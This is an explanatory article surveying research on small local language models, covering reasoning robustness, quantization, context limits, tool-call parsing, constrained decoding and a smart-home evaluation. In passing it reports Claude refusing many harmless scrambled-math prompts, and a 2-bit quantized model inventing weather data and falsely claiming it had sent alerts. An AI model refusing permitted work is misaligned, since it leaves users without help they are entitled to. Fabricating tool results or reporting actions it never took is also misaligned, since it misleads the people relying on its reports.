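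The results probably differ because a simple chain allows only one next step. In most real deductions, several rules apply at each point, and most of them don't lead to the conclusion. Two choices at each of ten steps give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible paths. A model that can follow a recipe of many steps may therefore still be unable to work out a timetable with a dozen interacting constraints.

A model's earlier reasoning can also make its later answers less accurate. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) asked models to solve several unrelated competition problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All five open-weight models they tested, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on that problem when others came before it. It is therefore better to ask a local model unrelated questions in separate conversations.

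### Order and wording

Reordering the premises of a problem doesn't change its logic, but it used to have a large effect on models' accuracy. Golsefid cites R-GSM, a 2024 test, in connection with losses of over 30% on deductive problems. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), reordering alone changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting the premises, such as from "A is in front of B" to "B is behind A", lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 by a further 9 and 11 points, respectively.

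A model's average accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many of its individual answers change. When the researchers added distracting statements, GPT-5-mini switched from right to wrong on 14.8% of problems and from wrong to right on 14.6%. Qwen3.5-27B gave matching answers to 75% of problem pairs when only the syntax differed, and to 60% when one version used negation. A user who rephrases a logic question and gets a different answer has good reason to distrust both answers.

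Order still matters for some problems. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found that shuffling the clauses significantly changed accuracy on every type of problem tested. Shuffling improved accuracy on one type, perhaps because it separated neighbouring clauses that together suggested a wrong structure.

Golikov and colleagues scrambled AIME problems, for example by reversing the order of the words or writing the text in a zigzag, and told the models exactly how to undo each change. Frontier systems mostly handled the changes, except that Claude refused many of the prompts, while open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. These figures measure more than reasoning, because unscrambling the text uses up tokens and any answer that hit the 32,000-token limit counted as wrong.

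### An audit of 15 very small models

The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the wording of the problem. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026; posted in May, revised in December) audited 15 open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Most of the analysis covers ten models trained to follow instructions, and the most detailed results cover five of those.

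The models took five tests: judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, sorting news by topic, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions from ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU-Pro. Each question came in five variants, which paraphrased the prompt, moved the instruction away from the text, added three solved examples, added an instruction to reason step by step, or only implied the task. Each model answered 500 questions per test in each variant.

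Moving the instruction lowered accuracy on the first two tests for all five models, by 6 to 47 points. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy at classifying sentences as positive or negative fell from 92% to 49%, no better than chance. The change made little difference on the science test and MMLU-Pro. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that separating a short text from its instruction may make it unclear whether the model should classify the text or continue it. Trying more than one layout is worthwhile when a harness asks a very small model to sort emails.

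Model size was a poor predictor of stability. On the same sentences, the best and worst variants (excluding step-by-step reasoning) differed by 8 points for Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and by 50 points for Mistral-7B.

The audit also measured calibration in two ways. The models stated their confidence in words, and the researchers separately read off the probability of the answer's first token. They sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

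ECE = Σ (*n* ÷ *N*) × |accuracy − average confidence|,

where *n* is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

On MMLU-Pro, the five models got only 16 to 29% of the questions right, and their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy. For Llama-3.2-3B, the error was 0.63 for stated confidence and 0.09 for token probabilities. A harness that can read token probabilities may therefore spot likely wrong answers much better than one that asks the model how confident it is. This doesn't work for every model, since Gemma 3 4B had an error of 0.50 even with token probabilities. On the easier tests, stated confidence wasn't consistently worse than token probabilities. The five models are older and weaker than Gemma 4 E2B, so the exact figures may not apply to it.

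The most surprising result came from a fault in the researchers' scoring. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning on ARC-Challenge, average accuracy fell from 80% to 14%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The scorer accepted an answer only if the reply, or its last line, began with the right letter, so it marked a reply ending in "The correct answer is C" as wrong even when C was right.

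Karmakar and Chatterjee then searched the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is". This raised average accuracy to 76%, recovering 94% of the loss. When they let each model add a single letter after its reasoning, accuracy reached 81%. So asking for reasoning had done little or no harm.

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) used three methods to extract the final number from the same Qwen3-8B answers to GSM8K and got scores of 55%, 88% and 90%. A suspiciously low score for a small model may therefore be due more to the test software than to the model.

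### Questions with no answer

Golsefid took 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, made some of them unanswerable in different ways, and tested four models on them, including phi4-mini, a small open-weight model. The models reliably flagged problems that lacked essential information or cited invented evidence. But all four did badly on problems with impossible premises, such as Maria baking 72 muffins and donating 80, and usually calculated an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility. In this example the answer is −8 muffins, which is clearly wrong, but many impossible problems give no such obvious sign.

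*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) offers the explanation that models check whether they have enough information to calculate, but not whether that information is true. In one example, Jones has 14 items, and the text gives no price. When the question mentioned only where Jones was born, the model replied that it couldn't work out the total. When the question included an invented price of $3, the model calculated 14 × $3 = $42 without comment.

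That answer is arguably fine, because a user who says "given that" may be supplying the price. It is harder to excuse answers that attributed an invented figure to the source text. Someone who asks a local model about a contract could get a confident calculation based on a figure that isn't in the contract.

Missing information isn't always detectable. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, a simulated user revealed a math problem about muffins bit by bit to Qwen3.5-9B. The model answered 72 × $2 = $144 before the user mentioned the donation, then corrected this to $108. The test counts the first answer as premature, but a person might well have given it too.

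A model may notice a problem and still answer. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) includes calculations for structures that would already have collapsed. One of the older or smaller models noted the flaw in eight replies, but five of those still gave numbers for a state that can't exist. It is therefore safer to read the reasoning, or at least ask for the assumptions, before relying on the result.

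### Excessive reasoning

Writing out intermediate steps improves accuracy, but models often continue long after this stops helping. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) asked the model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG file, which describes an image in code. At the default reasoning effort, the model took 21 minutes and wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning and 3,223 tokens of output. With reasoning off, it took 137 seconds.

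The slow drawing was better, with a correctly shaped bicycle frame and wings that reached the handlebars, but Willison didn't think it was worth the wait. A request for a plain circle led to several minutes of reasoning about colour palettes and an unrequested animated design. Willison recommends starting with low reasoning effort or none. The Chinese technology site Leiphone reports similar complaints, including one from a user whose model reasoned for half an hour before writing a simple game.

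Training probably encourages this. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model is not penalized for checking it repeatedly, and a distilled model can copy the habit from its teacher. Mia and Amini cite an analysis by Wang and Zhu in which 52 to 88% of reasoning tokens came after the answer could be recovered from the preceding text. Some developers now reward shorter solutions.

Models that write more reasoning don't reliably reason better than models that write less. In *HyperLogic*, the two most accurate models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, wrote less than half as much as GLM-5.3. Among models that people can run at home, Artificial Analysis found in April that Qwen3.5 27B used about 2.5 times as many tokens as Gemma 4 31B but scored only 3 points higher on its index.

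Within a single model, higher effort does help. Artificial Analysis lists these results for Qwen3.8-27B on the current index:

| Reasoning effort | Index score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Extra high (default) | 20 | 28.8 |
| Medium | 18 | 23.3 |
| Low | 16 | 19.7 |
| Off | 10 | 13.3 |

Low effort achieves four-fifths of the score in about two-thirds of the time. Going from no reasoning to a little raises the score more than going from low to extra high.

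A model can run out of room before it answers, because reasoning uses up context and most programs also limit how much a model may write. Willison's program had a default context of 8,192 tokens, and the model used all of it reasoning about even simple problems. Raising the limit solved this.

A low limit on output length can make a good model score badly. Verma changed only the maximum number of tokens that Qwen3-8B could write per GSM8K problem, with its separate reasoning mode off. With 256 tokens, the model scored 52% and hit the limit on 59% of the problems. With 1,024, it scored 93%. In a separate run with reasoning on and a limit of 256, it never reached a final answer section and scored 8%.

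Even a generous token limit may not be enough for harder problems. Mia and Amini allowed the Qwen3.5 models 34,000 tokens for each of 60 AIME problems.

| Model | Cut off before finishing | Right among finished answers | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 86.7% | 100% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 46.7% | 96.9% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.7% | 97.6% | 67% |

Nearly all the finished answers were right, so most failures were unfinished attempts. A higher limit would help, but it wouldn't bring the models close to 97% overall, because the unfinished problems were probably the hardest.

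Mia and Amini also found a way to shorten the reasoning without retraining. Most layers in these models keep a running summary of the text, in which older content gradually fades. The researchers doubled the rate of fading, so a layer that had kept 99% of its summary from one token to the next would keep 0.99², or about 98%. Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning on AIME became 17% shorter, the share of unfinished answers fell from 47% to 22%, and the model solved 12 more of the 60 problems. Slower fading had the opposite effect and sometimes sent the 2B model into endless loops. Mia and Amini tested only mathematics, so their results don't show whether the change is harmless for other work.

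### What a calculator can and cannot fix

When a model finishes a logic problem but gets it wrong, the error is usually in its reasoning rather than its comprehension of the text. *LogicGraph* (2026) sorted models' errors and found relatively few in comprehension. Most were invalid deductions, such as concluding from a wet street that it must have rained, or conclusions drawn before all the necessary premises had been established. The evidence comes largely from bigger models, but small ones are unlikely to do better.

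Small models are also worse at recovering from a mistake. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted a wrong intermediate result into a worked solution and let the model continue. Accuracy fell from 95% to 39% for Gemma 3 4B and by 35 points for Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 7 points for GPT-5.2 and 3 for Qwen3-235B. A calculator is therefore especially useful to a very small model, because it prevents arithmetic errors that the model would otherwise carry through to its final answer.

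It can't prevent the error in the muffin problem. A model that wrongly leaves out the ten small muffins could write this line of Python:

```python
(6 * 12 * 3/4 - 10) * 2
```

*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested whether having a model write and run code makes it more robust to changes in a problem, using 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems and the closed model Claude Haiku 4.5. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, accuracy dropped by 1.3 points when the researchers altered the problems. Two methods that used code were no more robust, and the small differences between the three methods could be due to chance.

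Code can do more than arithmetic. Qwen reports that a code tool raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 90.0 to 94.6 on visual mathematics problems and from 65.7 to 85.6 on BabyVision, a test of visual reasoning. The BabyVision gain may come partly from using code to crop and enlarge images. A program can also systematically search thousands of combinations, which a timetable with many constraints requires. The model then only has to translate the constraints into code, so the user can check a short list of rules instead of a long chain of reasoning.

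## The same model in different set-ups

*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on fifteen data-processing tasks, using a single 24 GB graphics card. With the same parameters, the model succeeded in 12% of attempts when it had to submit everything in one reply, and in 77% when it could open files, run its code and correct the results. Storing parameters at 4 bits, as most people do at home, usually lowers scores by a few points at most. A context limit that is too low, or a parser that doesn't fit the model, can lower them far more and make a capable model look useless.

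### How rounding changes a model

To quantize a parameter *x*, software divides it by a step size *s*, rounds the result to a whole number *q*, and stores *q*. When the model runs, it uses the approximation *s* × *q*. Suppose all the parameters in a group lie between −0.7 and 0.7, and one of them is 0.34:

| Bits | Step size | 0.34 becomes | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0055 | 0.342 | 0.003 |
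| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.117 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 |

Each bit removed at least doubles the rounding error, and at 2 bits this parameter is rounded to zero. A single unusually large parameter also widens the gap between the values that every parameter in its group can take.

Better methods than plain rounding use sample text to find which errors matter. GPTQ adjusts the remaining parameters to compensate for each rounding error, and AWQ protects the parameters that affect the output most. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods with plain rounding on Qwen3-4B. At 4 bits, plain rounding lowered the average score on six reasoning tests by 11.3 points, while GPTQ lowered it by 0.9 and AWQ raised it by 0.7. The choice of sample text also affected the results. With GPTQ at 3 bits, the model's accuracy was 28% using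 Wikipedia articles and 65% using its own mathematical reasoning. Two files labelled "4-bit" can therefore differ a lot in quality.

Rounding errors slightly shift the probabilities of the next token. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this mostly changes close decisions. A small shift can make a model choose the wrong tool when two tools are almost tied, but it makes no difference when the model strongly favours the right one.

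### Where the losses become serious

Lian and colleagues measured reasoning and tool calls at 4 and 3 bits. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, Prejzner (2026) tested three Polish-focused models with weather tools, at precisions down to 2 bits. The table also includes results from García-Carrasco and colleagues' data-processing tasks and Jang and colleagues' tests with simulated telecom customers. All figures are percentages.

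| Test | Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six reasoning tests (GPTQ) | Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | – | 71.6 | 67.1 | – |
| | *Comparison:* Qwen3-30B | 74.8 | – | 74.6 | 74.7 | – |
| Tool calls over several turns (GPTQ) | Qwen3-4B | 52.1 | – | 50.9 | 31.4 | – |
| | *Comparison:* Qwen3-30B | 55.9 | – | 54.1 | 47.3 | – |
| Weather tools, in Polish | Bielik 7B | – | 44.8 | 50.7 | 46.3 | 14.9 |
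| | PLLuM 8B | – | 19.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 1.5 |
| | Bielik 11B | – | 80.6 | 53.7 | 71.6 | 4.5 |
| Data processing | Qwen3.5-4B | 69.3 | – | 77.3 | – | – |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 81.3 | – | 80.0 | – | – |
| Telecom customer service | Gemma 4 26B A4B | 54.2 | – | 50.7 | – | – |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 96.3 | – | 96.9 | – | – |

Most losses at 4 bits are small, and in the data-processing and telecom tests they could all be due to chance. The exception is Bielik 11B, which scored 27 points lower at 4 bits than at 8. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) also found no significant loss on competitive programming problems for four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For reasoning models, *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) described 4-bit weights as lossless and warned of risks at lower precision.

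Small models start to lose a lot of accuracy at 3 bits. On the tool-call test, Qwen3-4B lost 21 points and the 30B model lost 9. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), 3-bit AWQ cut a 1.5B model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 85.6% to 47.0%, while a 14B model lost an average of 4 points across several tests. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) also found that low-bit rounding especially harms smaller models' ability to carry out the steps of a calculation. This pattern does not appear at 4 bits, where the 32B model had the largest drop in the programming test, about 3 points.

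At 2 bits, all three of Prejzner's models collapsed. The 11B model failed 64 times, and in 37 of those cases it answered without calling any tool. All but one of those answers contained a temperature or forecast that the model had never looked up, or a false report that it had sent an alert.

The 11B model's low score at 4 bits is harder to explain, because the model did better at 3 bits. The difference between those two scores is no longer statistically significant once Prejzner removes near-duplicate tasks, but individual files can be faulty. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 95.3% at 16 bits, 92.1% at 4 bits and only 65.1% at 8 bits. Testing the exact file on a few of one's own tasks is worthwhile before relying on it.

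### Damage that the final score misses

Jang and colleagues found that quantization had a large effect on a model slightly over the size limit, Gemma 4 31B. In the telecom test, 19.5% of its calls at 16 bits named a tool it didn't have, compared with 38.3% at 4 bits. Nearly all of these calls named real tools that only the simulated customer could use, such as the switch for the phone's airplane mode. Yet the model's final score fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%, because the test allows up to ten failed calls per conversation and the model often recovered. With a limit of two failed calls, the gap between the versions would have been 16.7 points.

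The smaller models fared better. Gemma 4 26B A4B made the same mistake in 19.3% of its calls at 16 bits and 23.1% at 4 bits, a difference that could be due to chance. Qwen3.6-27B made it in less than 0.5% of calls at either precision. If a model rarely makes a given mistake at full precision, rounding to 4 bits doesn't seem to make that mistake much more common.

Quantization can also make a model depend more on its tools. In Mehboob and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B succeeded in 27 of the programming attempts at full precision, 17 of them without running any code. The 4-bit AWQ version succeeded in 25, all after running code. Quantization might therefore reduce performance more when the model has no code tool.

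Studies disagree on whether quantization makes models write longer reasoning. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* found no increase in output length, whereas Lian and colleagues found that 4-bit Qwen3-4B wrote 13% more reasoning in the tool-call test. A 13% increase hardly matters on a home graphics card, where a 4-bit model can generate text about three times as fast as a 16-bit one. The increase can be much larger at 3 bits, where Qwen3-4B quantized with AWQ wrote nearly four times as much on average across the reasoning tests.

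### More parameters or more bits

A user with a fixed amount of memory can choose between a larger model with fewer bits per parameter and a smaller one with more. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer and colleagues, 2025) compared such pairs from the Qwen3 family, counting the memory for both the parameters and the cache. On AIME 2025 mathematics problems, the 8B model at 8 bits (8.9 GB without the cache) consistently beat the 14B model at 4 bits (9.3 GB). The 14B model at 8 bits also beat the 32B model at 4 bits while using less memory.

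The result was different for very small models. The 4B model at 4 bits with 10,000 tokens of reasoning did better than the 1.7B model at 8 bits with 18,000. Both set-ups need about 3.9 GB including the cache, and the larger model finishes sooner because it writes less.

On GPQA Diamond, which requires more scientific knowledge, 4-bit precision generally made the best use of memory. This fits the finding that factual recall depends mainly on the number of parameters. The larger model also did better in García-Carrasco and colleagues' tests of practical tool use. Qwen3.5-9B at 4 bits succeeded in 80.0% of attempts and needed about 6.5 GB, while the 4B model at 16 bits succeeded in 69.3% and needs about 8 GB for its parameters alone. This is weak evidence for choosing the larger model, because the margins of error overlap and the 4B model did better at 4 bits than at 16.

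Most people running a model at home should probably start with the largest one that fits in memory at 4 bits, with room left for the context. Someone who mainly wants help with hard mathematics could also try a smaller model at 8 bits.

### When the context fills up

The model's context window, the computer's memory, and a setting in the program that runs the model each limit how long a conversation can be, and the lowest limit applies. In LM Studio, a desktop program for local models, Willison found a default setting of 8,192 tokens, one thirty-second of what Qwen3.8-27B can handle.

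Tools can use up that much quickly. Suppose a harness offers 20 tools with descriptions of 150 tokens each, plus 500 tokens of general instructions. If the model then opens a 4,000-token web page, it has fewer than 700 tokens left for the user's question, its reasoning and the answer.

When a conversation exceeds the context window, the program may cut the reply off mid-sentence or return an error, which reveals the problem. Other programs may drop the oldest part of the conversation without warning. If that part contained "never delete anything without asking me", the model can't follow the instruction because it no longer receives it. If the tool descriptions are gone, the model may invent a tool or answer from memory. To the user, the model seems to have become forgetful or disobedient. A user can check for this by mentioning an unusual word at the start of a long conversation and asking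 for it at the end.

A cap on the length of each reply can cause a similar failure. In pilot runs by García-Carrasco and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B at its default effort reached the cap after about 65,000 characters of reasoning and returned an empty answer. After they switched it to medium effort, the model succeeded in 93.3% of attempts, with a median of 8 tool calls.

**Long inputs.** Accuracy can also fall while the text still fits. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested how well five models with 7 to 72 billion parameters found facts hidden in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. On average across all tasks, 8-bit versions lost less than a point. 4-bit versions lost more as the texts got longer, with an average loss of 23 points at 128,000 tokens for the worst method, NF4. NF4 also lowered accuracy by up to 14 points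 in widely used languages other than English, compared with less than 5 in English. The results varied greatly between models. With NF4, Llama-3.1 70B lost 59 points on one retrieval test, while Qwen2.5 72B lost nothing.

Finding a fact is also much easier than understanding a whole book. Mekala and colleagues gave the models complete novels with pairs of claims, one true and one false. All five models could accept texts of that length, but even at 16 bits they judged both claims in a pair correctly only about 30% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably do better, but a long context window does not guarantee that a model can use all of it well.

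**Long tool lists.** Adding tools uses up context and gives the model more ways to choose wrongly. On the live requests in the Berkeley leaderboard, Qwen3 4B scored about 8 points lower with several tools available than with one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 11 points lower. The two sets contain different requests, so the number of tools may not explain the whole drop. Offering only the tools a task needs is still a simple precaution, and it saves context.

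### Templates and parsers

A chat program shows separate messages, but the model receives them as one continuous text. A chat template builds this text, adding markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. The template also inserts the tool descriptions. If the markers differ from those used in training, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, or fail to recognise the tool descriptions.

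A parser does the reverse and looks for tool calls in the model's output. The same request can take quite different forms:

```
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Ottawa"}}
[get_weather(city="Ottawa")]
```

Machine Learning Mastery's *Comparing Local Tool Calling* notes that the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 write Python-style calls, like the second line, while larger Llama models use JSON, like the first. It also describes a Mistral template that automatically adds tool-use instructions, which makes calls more reliable when there are several tools. Two people running the same model file can therefore be giving it different instructions without knowing it.

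Strict parsing can reverse the result of an experiment. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compares 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B on tasks in which a tool temporarily fails. Under one prompt, the 8-bit version scored 28.3 points higher than the 4-bit version. When Hu rescored the same outputs with a stricter parser, the 8-bit version scored 15.0 points lower, because it broke the required format far more often.

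Prejzner's test rejected some correct answers because the model returned the number 46.4 where the format required the text "46.4". The 7B model had a more serious problem in tasks with three different tools. It wrote the first two calls correctly but put the third tool's name in the wrong field, so that tool never ran.

Devstral, a 24-billion-parameter model, tried to use the code tool on 42% of the problems in Mehboob and colleagues' test but made a valid call on only 8.7%. Its developer designed it for programming agents, so a mismatch with the harness seems at least as likely an explanation as a lack of ability.

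### Two verdicts on Phi-4-mini

Phi-4-mini, Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter model, scored very differently in two hobby benchmarks. AI-Radar's *Small LLM and Tool-Calling Benchmark* summarises a test of 21 small models in which Phi-4-mini tied for first place with a score of 0.880. In *Google Said It Had Native Function Calling. I Tested It*, Vilius reports that it passed one of six scenarios (16.7%), but elsewhere in the post lists it among the models that scored zero.

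Parsing affected scores in the first benchmark. Five models needed custom parsers, and LFM2.5, with 1.2 billion parameters, rose from 0.640 to 0.880 once it had one. Gemma 3 fell from 0.600 to 0.550, perhaps because the new parser also recognised wrong calls that the old one had missed. Phi-4-mini wasn't among the five, so an ordinary parser could evidently read its calls. In the second test, Phi-4-mini passed one of six scenarios, but Vilius doesn't describe the parser. One scenario checks that a model makes no needless call, so a program that recognised none of Phi-4-mini's calls could have given it the same score.

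The tasks also differ. The first benchmark mainly tests whether a model calls tools at the right times, and AI-Radar reports that cautious models did well. Most of Vilius's scenarios require a call, so a model that often doesn't make one could do well in the first test and badly in the second, even if it behaves the same way in both.

Vilius's result for Gemma 4 E4B also suggests a problem with the set-up. The model passed two scenarios and didn't call a tool even when asked to read a file. In the OpenJarvis tests, the same model completed 56% of retail and airline tasks, each of which needs several tool calls.

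Differences in the tasks and scoring are probably enough to explain the disagreement, and a parsing fault may have widened it. Only the raw outputs could settle this. In any case, the second test's six scenarios are too few to show that Phi-4-mini can't use tools.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents formatting errors by checking every possible next token against a schema, a formal description of the allowed output. This one allows only an object with a whole number of minutes:

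```json
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "duration_minutes": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1}},
 "required": ["duration_minutes"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

Suppose a user asks for a half-hour meeting, and the model has already written the field's name and a colon. The probabilities below are invented, and each option is one token.

| Next token | Probability before | Allowed? | Probability after |
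|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | Yes | 91% |
| 180 | 5% | Yes | 9% |
| A quotation mark | 30% | No | 0% |
| half | 15% | No | 0% |

The software sets the probabilities of the forbidden tokens to zero and divides the others by their total, 0.55. It repeats this for every token until the object is complete. The schema rules out "half", but it still allows 180 minutes, which is wrong.

In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Constrained decoding raised the share of outputs that matched the schema from between 78.6% and 92.9%, depending on the model, to 100% for all five. Constrained decoding fixed errors such as text in place of a number, but not errors of meaning, for example in requests that needed several calls.

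*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) compared a strict schema with a prompt that only asked for JSON, using three older models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. One likely reason is that the schema had room only for the answer, so the models couldn't write intermediate steps. The loss was much smaller for a program that accepts only valid JSON, since 12.0% of outputs were both valid and correct without the schema, compared with 11.0% with it.

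Ray's calendar test is more worrying. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn requests into calendar entries, and its output was always valid, both with the prompt alone and with the schema. But the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% with the prompt alone to 48.0% with the schema. Nearly all the errors with the schema were wrong durations, including a 30-minute meeting entered as 180 minutes.

**The reply.** Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that studies like this blame the decoder for differences in the prompt or the output format. They prove that constraints can't make a correct answer less likely if the schema allows it and the prompt and prior reasoning stay the same. If *Z*₁, *Z*₂ and so on are the total probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step, then

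probability with constraints = probability without ÷ (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … ).

No *Z* is greater than 1, so the result can't be smaller than before.

In one test, models had to join the last letters of several names. Qwen3.5-4B scored 71.6% when it reasoned inside a JSON object with constrained decoding. When it reasoned freely first and produced the JSON in a second step, it scored 87.7% without constraints and 88.8% with them. Reasoning inside JSON caused the loss here, while the constraints helped slightly. Part of the gain came from telling the decoder exactly how many letters the answer had, which a user often can't do for other tasks.

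The proof also casts doubt on Ray's calendar result. If the unconstrained outputs already fitted the schema every time, masking should have changed almost nothing. A drop of 43.5 points suggests that something else differed. For example, the decoder may have required an order or spacing that the schema doesn't specify, or the software may have had a fault. Whatever the cause, the user still gets the wrong meeting, so it makes sense to compare a few calls with constraints on and off.

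Both papers support letting the model reason freely and constraining only the final call. In a smaller experiment by Ray with four models, this approach gave 40.7% correct answers, compared with 26.8% when a strict schema applied from the start. Nguyen and colleagues' single-pass version adds fewer than 15 tokens, while a separate formatting step nearly doubles the total. Constraints are especially useful for tool names, because the harness has the complete list. Jang and colleagues point out that constraining the names would block the calls to nonexistent tools that their quantized Gemma model kept making.

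### Checking and retrying

A harness can also check a call after the model has written it. If the call is invalid, the harness returns an error message and the model tries again. If attempts were independent, one retry would raise the chance of a valid call from 78.6%, the lowest rate in Chavan's test, to 95%, and a second would raise it to 99%. The model would make 1.26 attempts per call on average. Real attempts aren't independent, though. A program that always picks the most probable token will usually produce the same bad call from the same text, so the retry has to include the error message. Retries can also be slow, because the model may repeat its reasoning in full each time, and reasoning is often the slow part.

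Retries help only with errors the harness can detect. A format check, for example, would not have caught the 180-minute meeting. In Prejzner's test, a repair step raised the 8-bit 7B model's pass rate from 44.8% to 56.7%, mostly by correcting calls that had the tool's name in the wrong field. The 11B model didn't make that mistake, and its rate stayed at 80.6%.

A good error message can save time overall. When a call failed, Jang and colleagues prompted the 4-bit Gemma 4 31B to diagnose the failure, showed it the available tools again, and allowed up to three corrections. Calls to nonexistent tools fell from 38.3% to 2.9%, the average number of calls per conversation fell from 9.4 to 6.2, and the score rose from 65.4% to 71.3%. The same prompt didn't help Gemma 4 26B A4B, whose score fell by 4.2 points at 4 bits, possibly by chance.

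Running the result is a stronger check than validating its format, which is probably why the tools helped so much in García-Carrasco and colleagues' experiment. A description of the input files alone raised the 4-bit Qwen3.5-4B's score only from 12.0% to 21.3%, while the full set of tools raised it to 77.3%. The 2B model improved only from 4.0% to 10.7%, because it often didn't follow the tool format. Even with tools, a model that solved a task once didn't always solve it again. The 9B model succeeded in 80% of attempts but completed only 60% of the tasks on all five tries, compared with 93% for Qwen3.5-27B.

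Retrying is safe for a calculation or a search but not for every action. If an email tool sends a message and then times out, the harness may report a failure, and a second attempt would send the message again. Before repeating such an action, the harness should check whether the first attempt worked.

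## Measurements and reports from real use

Most of the results so far come from tasks that researchers designed as tests, and there is less evidence from real use. In a system that controls real household devices, Gemma 4 26B A4B did about as well overall as Claude Haiku 4.5, a hosted model, and was clearly worse only at writing code. The better small models give acceptable answers to most everyday chat questions. A larger model can take over the hard cases, but only if something signals that the small one can't handle them.

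### Five kinds of call in one system

Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, tested nine models in Wactorz, an open-source system built on Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices. Wactorz calls a language model at five points, and the researchers scored each one separately:

1. Intent: the model sorts the user's message into one of four categories, which are immediate device control, managing Home Assistant, a rule that should keep running, and everything else. It may write at most ten tokens.
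2. Request type: if the message is about managing Home Assistant, the model picks one of ten labels, such as "create automation" or "list devices".
3. Device control: for "turn off the TV", the model writes the exact command, using a list of every device in the building. If there is no TV, it should return an empty list.
4. Planning: for a rule such as "when the front door opens, turn on the hall light", the model works out which sensors, devices and small programs the rule needs.
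5. Code: the model writes those programs in Python.

The 280 test cases used the device lists of a real household and a real office. Device control was scored strictly, so a command that also switched on an unrequested lamp counted as a failure. Code only had to compile and define the right functions, so some code that passed might not have worked. The seven local models ran from 4-bit files on a DGX Spark, a small Nvidia desktop computer with 128 GB of memory. The table shows the percentage of cases each model got right, rounded to whole numbers, with the number of cases in brackets.

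| Model | Intent (36) | Request type (28) | Device control (116) | Planning (50) | Code (50) | All (280) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 50 | 71 | 34 | 8 | 24 | 33 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 61 | 79 | 62 | 30 | 36 | 53 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 92 | 93 | 51 | 52 | 38 | 58 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 83 | 89 | 56 | 46 | 34 | 57 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 92 | 96 | 82 | 50 | 80 | 79 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 86 | 89 | 96 | 76 | 84 | 88 |
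| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 92 | 96 | 95 | 88 | 80 | 91 |
| *Hosted:* Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 82 | 94 | 90 |
| *Hosted:* Claude Sonnet 5 | 94 | 93 | 99 | 84 | 100 | 95 |

Gemma 4 26B A4B got 254 cases right (90.7%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 got 251 (89.6%). They were level overall, but Gemma was better at sorting messages and Haiku was better at writing code.

Code was the only kind of call where Gemma's deficit is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 5 solved ten code cases that Gemma failed, and Gemma solved none that Sonnet failed. If the two models were equally good, a split this one-sided would have a 0.2% chance of occurring (2 × (1/2)¹⁰). The split for device control was five to zero, which would have a 6% chance, so Sonnet may well be better at that too. The two sorting tasks had too few cases to detect a difference of a few points.

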